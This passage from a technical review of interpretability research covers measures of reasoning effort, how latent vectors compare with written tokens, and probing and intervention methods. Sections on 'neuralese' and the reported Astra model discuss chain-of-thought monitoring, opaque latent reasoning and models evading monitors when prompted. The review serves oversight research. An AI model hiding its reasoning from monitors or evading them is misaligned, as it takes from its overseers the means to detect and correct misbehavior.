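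The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and only two of the correlations were negative. Response length had an average correlation of −0.594, so longer responses were usually less accurate. The best measure of the model's confidence had a correlation of 0.605.

A correlation of 0.687 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation uses only five points, and averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual responses. With five points, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. It is stronger evidence that 30 of the 32 correlations were positive, although they share models and questions and so are not independent.

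The result also depends on the measure of distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.869 using Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 using KL divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the numerical instability of KL divergence when early predictions are spread over many tokens. They may be right, but a measure of effort would be more convincing if its correlation with accuracy didn't change sign when one reasonable formula replaced another.

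They then used the ratio to choose between responses. For each question, they generated 48 responses and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratio. On AIME 2025, this gave GPT-OSS-120B an accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, with about half the computation. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the difference is less than one question. The fairest comparison would be with a random half of the responses, which would take about as much computation.

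Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, which worked about as well as using the whole response. Most solutions have barely begun by then, so the ratio may reflect how good and bad responses differ at the start, rather than the effort that goes into solving the problem.

### Does late settling mean effort?

When Chen and colleagues set GPT-OSS to a higher level of reasoning effort, its accuracy rose but its deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spread its work over more tokens and needed less revision at each one. They therefore warn against comparing the ratio between models or settings.

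Of two responses to the same AIME problem, the incorrect one had a lower ratio of deep-thinking tokens but more than five times as many in total. The correct response had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0%, or about 700, were deep-thinking tokens. The incorrect response had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9%, or about 3,900, were deep-thinking tokens.

Late settling is also very common. Hu (2026) used a stricter rule in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, under which a token settles once its top prediction matches the final one and stays the same through all later layers. In five of six open models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. Llama's share may be low partly because the model repeated itself. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it got stuck in a loop and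 used only 45 different tokens, and repetitive text is easy to predict in early layers.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) argue in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* that the deep-thinking label, given to tokens that settle late, applies to too many tokens to be informative by itself. They looked for tokens whose final hidden states had an unusually strong statistical dependence on the correct answer. On average, 82% of these tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, but they made up only about 1% to 10% of all deep-thinking tokens. They conclude that depth is necessary for relevant reasoning but not sufficient. The 82% supports this only if it is well above the share of all tokens that settle late. If 80% of all tokens settled late, about 80% of a random selection would too.

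The late layers may only refine the prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, by skipping one layer at a time and measuring the effect on later computations. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction at the current position but had very little effect on later positions, apart from a few layers at the top. This suggests that most of the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next token without producing results that later steps reuse.

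They also checked whether models use deeper layers for harder problems. For each problem, they calculated the average depth of the layers that affected later predictions, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. This average didn't increase with the difficulty of MATH problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The prediction of a token can therefore settle in a late layer because several words fit and the model is still adjusting their probabilities, even if the reasoning behind it finished much earlier.

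### Do correct solutions take more computation?

The three measures give conflicting answers:

| Measure | What it counts | Correct solutions tend to have | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHi loss | New information in compressed hidden states | Higher values | Llama 3.2 3B |
| MTD | Failure of a shortcut to match the full model | Lower values | MiMo-7B, Mistral 7B |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Predictions that settle late | Higher values | GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Qwen3-30B |

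The first two studies conflict most clearly, because they used the same datasets and similar methods. Both had a model write several solutions to each problem, then randomly paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Guessing would pick the correct solution in a pair 50% of the time.

For Llama 3.2 3B, choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss did better than guessing on both MATH and GSM-8k, a set of grade-school math problems. Choosing the one with the lower next-token loss was right 71% of the time on GSM-8k but only about 52% on MATH. Correct solutions had high PHi loss and low next-token loss, which is surprising because the two losses usually rise together. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a good solution is both coherent and interesting.

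For MiMo-7B on MATH, the solution with the lower MTD was correct 67.1% of the time, and the one with the lower next-token loss was correct 73.3% of the time. When the same solution had both the lower MTD and the lower loss, it was correct 80.4% of the time. These figures imply that this happened in about two thirds of the pairs, and that in the rest, the solution with the lower loss was correct about 59% of the time. MTD therefore adds some information, but next-token loss is the better single measure. Results were similar on GSM-8k and for Mistral 7B, although Mistral 7B's margins were smaller.

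Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the models. Some may tend to oversimplify, so their correct solutions are the ones that took more work, while others may overcomplicate, so their correct solutions are the straightforward ones. The earlier PHi study offers some support for this. It separately analyzed pairs in which the wrong solution had the lower next-token loss, which might happen when a problem has a tempting but mistaken shortcut. In these pairs, high PHi loss was strongly associated with correct solutions for difficult MATH problems but not for easy ones.

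The deep-thinking results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning are the most likely to overcomplicate, so if the explanation is right, their correct solutions should show less effort. Chen and colleagues tested such models, and the correct solutions usually had a higher deep-thinking ratio. Either the explanation is wrong, or the ratio and MTD don't measure the same kind of effort.

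The measures themselves could also produce the conflict. The shortcut receives the full model's hidden state from the previous position. If the model has already computed what comes next, the shortcut may be able to read this from that state, and MTD will be low. A well-planned solution could therefore contain plenty of new information, which raises PHi loss, and still have low MTD. No one has tested this directly.

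The most useful experiment would apply all three measures to the same solutions from the same models. This is feasible, since training a shortcut for Mistral 7B took 9 to 11 hours on a consumer graphics card. Researchers could train a shortcut for Llama 3.2 3B and add a PHi layer to MiMo and Mistral. If correct solutions in Llama had high PHi loss and low MTD, the conflict would come from the measures. If both measures were high for correct solutions in Llama and low for those in MiMo, the conflict would come from the models. The comparison should match solutions by length, because all three measures are averages over tokens, and a long stretch of repetition could lower any of them.

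Even then, a correlation wouldn't show that more or less computation makes a solution correct. The MTD study includes a method that could test this by shifting the model's choice of tokens toward or away from those to which the shortcut assigns high probability. If straightforward solutions were better because they were straightforward, shifting toward the shortcut should raise accuracy. In preliminary experiments with large pretrained models, the method gave no clear improvement in reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that such a large change in how the model picks tokens may interfere with behavior it learned during later stages of training.

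A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows the true difficulty of each token in ordinary text. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* and instead use artificial tasks, such as arithmetic expressions of controlled length. Their models can repeat a block of layers a different number of times for each token. In an artificial language, the number of repetitions correlated at 0.46 to 0.65 with counts of the additions and multiplications involved, though the training data never indicated which tokens were hard. Researchers could use similar tasks to check PHi loss, MTD and the deep-thinking ratio in standard models against a known difficulty.

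Those experiments also give a reason to doubt that any measure of effort would track correctness closely. When Moosa and colleagues gave the models larger problems than those in their training data, the models used more repetitions but still failed to solve them.

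## How much more can a hidden state pass on than a written token?

In experiments on arithmetic problems, one vector that a model feeds back to itself replaces about two to five written tokens, often with some loss of accuracy. The usual estimate of about 2,700 times more compares only the storage size of a vector with that of a token.

### Where the ratio comes from

Most current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back in. In latent reasoning, the model feeds hidden states back to itself instead. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in its opening figure. A written token carries about 15 bits, which corresponds to a vocabulary of about 32,000. A hidden state with 2,560 coordinates of 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as many.

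Writers on AI safety use a similar comparison when they discuss "neuralese", their name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries 16.6 bits, about as many as a single coordinate, so they argue that a vector with thousands of coordinates could pass on over 1,000 times as much. They worry that such a gain would tempt developers to give up written reasoning. Linch (2026) points out in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that when a model writes out its steps, people, and weaker models they trust more, can read what it is working on. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI has already caught misbehavior in a model during training by monitoring its chain of thought.

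### Counting reliable bits

A better comparison would count only the bits that later layers can use, as the capacity formula from *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* does. If 500 of the 2,560 coordinates are effective and later layers can distinguish four levels in each, the vector holds 500 × 2 = 1,000 bits, or 67 tokens' worth. The formula assumes the model can produce every combination of levels, but a trained model may not be able to.

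Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, apply the same idea to whole solutions. (This is a different group from the one behind the deep-thinking ratio.) Their upper limits are

written reasoning: *N* × log₂(vocabulary size) bits

latent reasoning: *T* × *g* × *d* × *B*(eff) bits

where *N* is the number of written tokens, *T* the number of reasoning steps, *g* the number of vectors per step, *d* the width and *B*(eff) the reliable bits per coordinate.

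Suppose GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, solves a problem in three steps of eight tokens each. At 15.6 bits per token, the written solution can carry at most 374 bits. Three hidden vectors, one per step, would hold 36,864 bits at the full 16 bits per coordinate, about 100 times as many. But Kuratov and colleagues managed to store only about 0.5 bits per coordinate in Pythia-160M, which has the same width. At that rate, the three vectors would hold about 1,200 bits, about 3 times as many as the written solution.

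The bit count for written tokens is also an upper limit. If the tokens carried only 3.6 bits each, as in the book passages that Tarasov and colleagues measured, the ratio would be about 14. The true ratio is unknown because neither Chen and colleagues nor *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* measured the reliable bits in their own vectors.

Chen and colleagues' limits apply to information beyond what the prompt contains. If a model computes its vectors from the prompt without any random choice, as in the methods below, the prompt determines the vectors, so they add zero bits. The vectors can still add usable information, because later layers no longer have to do the calculation.

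### Ordinary models already pass hidden states forward

A language model keeps more than the written token when it computes the next one, although some accounts of neuralese state that it discards everything else. At every layer, attention computes two vectors from the hidden state at each position: a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give that position, and a value, which later positions add to their weighted sum. The model stores both in the KV cache, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the state that an ordinary transformer carries forward.

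The cache is large. Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, half of them keys and half values. Over 32 layers, that makes 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits. By the storage comparison, an ordinary model already passes forward some 60,000 times as much as the token. (The true information is far smaller, since the text so far determines all of it.)

The cache only saves time. Without it, the model would compute the same keys and values again, and later positions would still read them.

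The written token is a bottleneck only for passing information from late layers back to early ones. In a 32-layer model, attention in layer 20 reads keys and values made from the hidden states that entered layer 20 at earlier positions. If the model finishes a calculation in layer 30 at one position, later positions can use the result in layers 31 and 32 but not in layers 1 to 30. However long the text is, a chain of calculations in which each depends on the last can't run through more than 32 layers unless the model writes a token, which can carry the result back to layer 1.

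Written tokens can pass on enough information for many problems. If the intermediate result is 30, the token "30" carries all of it. The model can use several tokens for a longer result, and those tokens can also direct attention to details still in the cache. Written tokens become a constraint when the result is hard to put into words, as with a set of weights over many partial solutions.

### How many written tokens does a vector replace?

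Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested two methods, Coconut and CODI. Both feed the final-layer hidden state back as the next input, though CODI passes it through a small network first. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps, then replaces those steps with vectors one at a time during training. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that this replacement is equivalent to an information bottleneck problem in which the past steps are the input and the remaining steps serve as the label.

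The models used six vectors for every question. GSM8k-Aug consists of arithmetic word problems whose solutions are short equations. The questions in PrOntoQA and ProsQA are about whether something belongs to a category, given a list of rules. The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.2-1B. The token counts include the answer.

| Task | Tokens with written reasoning | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
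|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 29.7 | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 85.6 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| ProsQA | 42.6 | 87.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

Excluding the answer, written reasoning on the arithmetic problems takes about 25 tokens, so each vector replaces about four. On PrOntoQA, each vector appears to replace 14. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short on the two logic tasks, the models nearly always gave the same answer even with no vectors. The models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it to reach their final answers.

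Latent reasoning still had the highest accuracy on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to training on worked solutions, which the latent models had and the models that answered immediately did not. This is a simpler explanation than the parallel search through many paths proposed in earlier work. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in all three ways on the same data, the accuracies of latent reasoning and immediate answers were within 0.4 percentage points of each other on both logic tasks.

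The same control also gave discouraging results for latent reasoning on arithmetic. Latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points below and 5.9 points above an immediate answer, and 3.5 to 29.3 points below written reasoning. These models had to learn three ways of answering at once, which may have held back their latent reasoning.

Using six vectors instead of 25 tokens also cuts the chain of calculations the model can do to about a quarter of the length, because each vector or token gives the result one more pass through the whole stack. Latent reasoning can send more information back to the early layers at each step, but these methods take fewer steps.

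### Longer problems and narrower vectors

The strongest results for latent reasoning come from a method that restricts the vectors fed back to the model. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) turn the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, then feed back the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings instead of the hidden state itself.

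On four sets of arithmetic problems, their version of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 55.8% accuracy with 10.3 vectors, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning with 56.5 tokens. They report this as a 5.5-fold reduction in length, but much of that reduction seems to come from a wordy baseline. On GSM8k-Aug, their written solutions averaged 70 tokens and were 49.4% accurate, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe's, with the same base model, took about 25 tokens and were 59.4% accurate. The method trains each vector to stand for two tokens, so a 25-token solution should take about 12.5 vectors, and the method used 12.8 on this dataset. A version that trains each vector to stand for four tokens used 6.8 and lost some accuracy.

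Deng and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems:

| | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | AIME 2024 accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 73.8% | 2,766 | 17.7% | 4,016 |
| Averaged token embeddings | 79.8% | 759 | 19.2% | 1,484 |
| Raw hidden states | 67.8% | 698 | 7.8% | 1,509 |

They limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens or vectors. The written solutions to AIME problems averaged 4,016 tokens, so nearly all must have hit the limit, which makes the comparison unfair to written reasoning. The result on MATH-500 is more convincing because the average is well below the limit, although some longer solutions may have been cut short too.

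Raw hidden states did worse than averaged embeddings on both tests, even though they are less restricted. According to Deng and colleagues, this is because final-layer hidden states lie in a different region of the space from token embeddings, and the early layers have only learned to process embeddings. If so, these models are limited by what their early layers can process, not by the number of coordinates.

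They also estimate that the evidence in a latent chain is spread over three or four alternative solutions. That would be a modest advantage over a single written token. Listing four tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, with a 7-bit weight for each, takes 4 × (17 + 7) = 96 bits, about as many as six written tokens, while the vector takes up 32,768 bits.

### What limits the vectors in practice

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug with several kinds of guidance:

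- **Answers only.** Latent reasoning reached at most 18.3%, compared with 18.7% for immediate answers and 43.1% for written reasoning. The training signal faded before it reached the later vectors.
- **Replacing written steps one at a time.** Accuracy rose to 31.2%.
- **Adding a decoder** that had to reconstruct each written step from its vector. Accuracy rose to 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two.

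A single GPT-2 vector has more than enough bits to store a short equation, so the gain from a second vector suggests that the usable capacity is much smaller. But a second vector also gives the model another pass through its layers, which might also explain the gain. Giving the model the extra pass with a vector that carries no information could separate the two effects. With one vector for every written token, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it.

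Chen and colleagues also tried training each vector to match the average embedding of the tokens in the written step, which lowered accuracy to 23.2%. The target itself was poor, since the model answered only 41.2% of the problems even when they gave it the averages of the correct steps. An average discards word order, so it can't distinguish "8 − 3" from "3 − 8", however many coordinates it has.

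To measure what the vectors contained, Chen and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the written steps from them. Methods with lower reconstruction loss had higher accuracy, and they conclude that the information in the vectors strictly limits reasoning. That conclusion is too strong because they compared only a few training methods, one of which already included training on reconstruction. The loss also rose from the first vector to the sixth, which they interpret as information decaying along the chain. However, later steps may be harder to predict, for instance because they involve larger numbers. To show a decay, they would have to subtract the loss from each step's entropy, which gives the information the vector contains about that step.

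The training objective matters as much in other uses of latent vectors. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* compresses the web pages that a search agent retrieves into 128 vectors. This cut the agent's total token use by 70% to 89% and made its answers more accurate in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, the agent got 23.5% of answers exactly right with vectors trained to preserve its next action, 17.0% with vectors of the same number and size trained to reconstruct the pages, and 21.5% with the full text. Using 8 vectors instead of 128 lowered the F1 score, which gives partial credit, from 31.5 to 26.3, about the same as with the full text. The agent needed only a little of what was on the pages, so these savings don't show that the vectors hold more than text could.

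### Would a wide channel hide reasoning?

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, in which a model applies some of its layers more than once at the same position. Hidden states from later layers return to earlier ones without passing through a written token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that several researchers worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until their models' reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

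Hashim reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is a more useful measure for oversight than bits, because a model has to write something down only when a chain of calculations is too long for its layers. If looping turns 100 layers into 200, the model can do twice as many calculations that depend on one another before it has to write. A wide channel might replace written reasoning altogether if the model could use it thousands of times, but a single use adds one more pass of hidden computation.

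eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI also states there that such models could evade its monitors, mainly when testers told them to, but that it found no reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the added difficulty to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. Testing his explanation would require two equally capable models, one with loops and one without. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well their models can be monitored.

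Vectors are also harder to check than text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that latent reasoning has no separate steps a person can edit, and the relevant information is often spread across many coordinates and several steps.

Yet Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode much of the latent reasoning in their models. They applied the model's output layer to each vector and looked at the ten most likely tokens. In one problem, the model had to find the total time needed to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum.

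The search found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. It found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases. However, the search could take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate of correct solutions fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because the vectors mostly encoded the results of calculations rather than their inputs.

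A second method doesn't require the solution in advance. It proposes a calculation that a vector might encode, changes one number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, the method found a verified solution for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and for 93% when one check in three was enough. It worked much less well on incorrect answers, which are often the most important ones to understand when monitoring a model. With Llama-3.2-1B, the rate for Coconut was up to 49 percentage points lower.

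Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it. Their models had also learned from written solutions, which may be why the vectors were readable. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples could be much harder to decode. Chen and colleagues' answer-only models are a small test of this. Their decoder recovered little of the written steps from those vectors, but the vectors didn't improve the answers either. Both studies used small models, and neither found vectors that clearly improved a model's reasoning while remaining unreadable.

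## What does it show when a probe finds information in a hidden state?

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some piece of information and that the probe can extract it. The presence of the information means little, because a hidden state contains nearly everything that one could work out from the text. How easily a probe extracts the information is more informative. Probing alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which has to be tested by changing the hidden state.

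### Why presence proves so little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the problem for BERT. They assumed that no two sentences give the same hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for many transformers. Let S be a sentence, R its hidden states, and T a property of the sentence, such as the part of speech of its third word. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions:

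I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The hidden states R carry exactly as much information about the property as the sentence S does. They can't carry more, because the model computes R from S, and they can't carry less, because someone with unlimited computing power could work back from R to S. The same is true for whether the text is sarcastic or contains a bug. It is also true of a network with random weights, since its hidden states also identify the text.

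On this view, a probe only gives a lower bound on a quantity that doesn't depend on the model:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's cross-entropy

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They also concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the hidden states.

Their experiments show that real probes can miss information. They trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's hidden states or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe left only 0.23. BERT's hidden states identify the word, so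 they can't contain less information about its part of speech than the word alone does, and the Turkish BERT probe must have failed to extract some of it.

### Measuring what a reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study ease of extraction, but didn't offer a way to measure it. One measure is usable information, which Xu and colleagues define as the drop in cross-entropy that the best predictor in a chosen family achieves by seeing the hidden state.

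Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. At layer 5, the best linear probe is right 90% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 90%. Its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, so the layer has 0.53 bits of linearly usable information. At layer 15, the best linear probe is right 99% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 99%, so the usable information is 0.92 bits. The total information is the same at both layers, but the model's computation between them has made more of it usable by a linear probe.

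This also resolves the apparent paradox in the Turkish result. A particular kind of probe can extract less information from BERT's hidden states than from fastText's vectors, even though the hidden states can't contain less information in total.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently simple family of predictors, the estimation error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples.

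More recent work uses two variants. The first scores a single example by comparing the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label with the input and without it. If seeing a review lowers that probability from 50% to 10%, the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative score means the predictor would have done better without the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second variant, which counts only the information that a vector adds to some other variable. If that variable is the identity of the current word, the measure shows how much a probe gains from context.

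### What a wide vector lets a probe fit

A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers: a weight for each coordinate and an offset. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how many labelings such a classifier can fit. With *p* points and *N* adjustable numbers, the number of ways that a linear boundary can split the points into two classes is

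2 × [C(*p* − 1, 0) + C(*p* − 1, 1) + … + C(*p* − 1, *N* − 1)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line.

Orhan (2014) sets out the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. It adds one point at a time. Every split of the old points gives at least one split of the enlarged set. It gives two if the boundary can pass through the new point, because shifting the boundary slightly then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one adjustable number, so the number of extra splits equals the count for the old points with *N* − 1 in place of *N*. Repeating this step gives the formula.

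A classifier with two weights and an offset can make 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible splits of a square's four corners. The other two splits separate the corners whose coordinates have the same sign from those whose coordinates have opposite signs. This is the task on which a linear classifier extracted zero bits in the earlier example.

A linear probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit every labeling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half of all labelings of 8,194. The share it can fit drops sharply around that size, from about 98% at 8,000 points to 1% at 8,400. The probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on 1,000 texts even if a researcher labels them by flipping a coin.

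Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence, and researchers have to test probes on texts held out from training. Cover also showed that a perfect fit can leave the class of a new point ambiguous, because some perfectly fitting boundaries would put the point in one class and others in the other. If every labeling that a probe can fit is equally likely, about 98% of new points are ambiguous after 8,194 training examples, and 11% still are after 40,970. Real properties are easier to learn because hidden states with the same label tend to cluster.

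Another safeguard is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. To move a probe's score by 1, a coordinate that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1, while a coordinate that varies by 0.01 needs a weight of 100. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is 10,000 times as large for the second coordinate. Weight decay therefore makes a probe rely mostly on directions in which hidden states vary a lot, so the linear dimension matters more than the width. But a strongly penalized probe can miss a property that the model encodes in a direction with little variance.

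### Random labels

Testing a probe on held-out texts doesn't reveal every kind of memorization. A probe that memorizes a tag for each word will also do well on new sentences, because they contain many of the same words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. They called predicting these random tags a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

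The probes were trained on hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of its accuracy could have come from memorizing words. With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though knowing each word's usual part of speech is part of knowing a language. Control tasks can also rank probes misleadingly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on random tags. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on the words, which hidden states encode, so success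 on a control task isn't due to the probe alone.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a type of probe and how to train it:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits.
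2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with larger blocks until the receiver has all the labels.

A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a shorter code than one that has to memorize thousands of separate cases, even if both end up equally accurate.

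At ELMo's embedding layer, probes were more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The vector there depends only on the word, which completely determines the random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The real tags still had a shorter code length, about 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, and accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

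Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer above the embeddings had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192,000 bits. With random weights above the embeddings, the accuracy was still 95.7%, but the code length was 294,000 bits.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original version to parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Other researchers now design the random labels around a shortcut they suspect the probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will work when patched into another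 run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position.

One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

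### Readable but unused

A model can fail to use information that a probe can find in its hidden states. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), five models reviewed code for security flaws. When asked for a yes or no answer, they were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Probes on the same models' hidden states were right 72% to 77% of the time. The test had only 152 samples, so each probe's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but the gap is much larger. The comparison still favors the probes because they were trained on labeled examples of similar code. A better prompt, or a few examples in it, might have narrowed the gap.

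The coin-flip experiment described earlier is a cleaner case because the researchers knew when the result of the flip mattered. A probe could read the result throughout, but removing it affected the model's predictions only while it still mattered.

### Erasing, patching and steering

The coin-flip experiment used erasing, one of three common ways to intervene on a hidden state. Let *w* be a vector of length 1 that points from the average hidden state of texts without some property to the average of texts with it. Erasing removes the part of a hidden state *h* that lies along *w*:

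*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

After that, the two groups of texts have the same average, so any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Because cross-entropy is convex, letting scores vary around this average can only increase the loss. No linear probe can therefore do better than predicting the property's overall frequency every time, and the linearly usable information is exactly zero, at least for the texts used to compute the averages. For a property with *k* possible values, removing at most *k* − 1 directions is enough. Erasing a yes/no property removes one direction out of 4,096 and leaves nearly everything else in the vector intact.

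Erasing doesn't remove information that a linear probe can't read. If texts with the property lie at +1 or −1 equally often along some direction and the rest lie at 0, both groups average 0 and there is nothing to erase, but a later layer could square the value and recover the property. Even if the vector at one position loses all trace of a property, attention may retrieve it from an earlier position. So when erasing doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the property in another form or get it from another position.

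Patching copies a hidden state, or the part of it along a chosen direction, from one run of the model into another. If replacing only that part changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the direction can influence the answer. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to shift the output in a chosen way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction that separates tests from real use, and applies it both as a probe and as a steering vector. By Cover's theorem, a linear boundary could separate 32 prompts in general position under any labeling, so evidence for the direction has to come from new prompts and from the effects of steering.

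In *Legible Failures* (2026), models must track which item in a prompt goes with which name, out of six options, despite distracting text. When a model answers wrongly, a probe can often read the right option from its hidden states. If the probe's reading differs from the model's answer, the repair method adds a vector toward the probe's option, without access to the correct answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested. The right option was therefore present in hidden states where the model had failed to use it, and later layers could respond once the signal was stronger.

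### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change a model's output through a direction that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers don't use it. The second affects the output language, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The output language must therefore depend on information from somewhere else.

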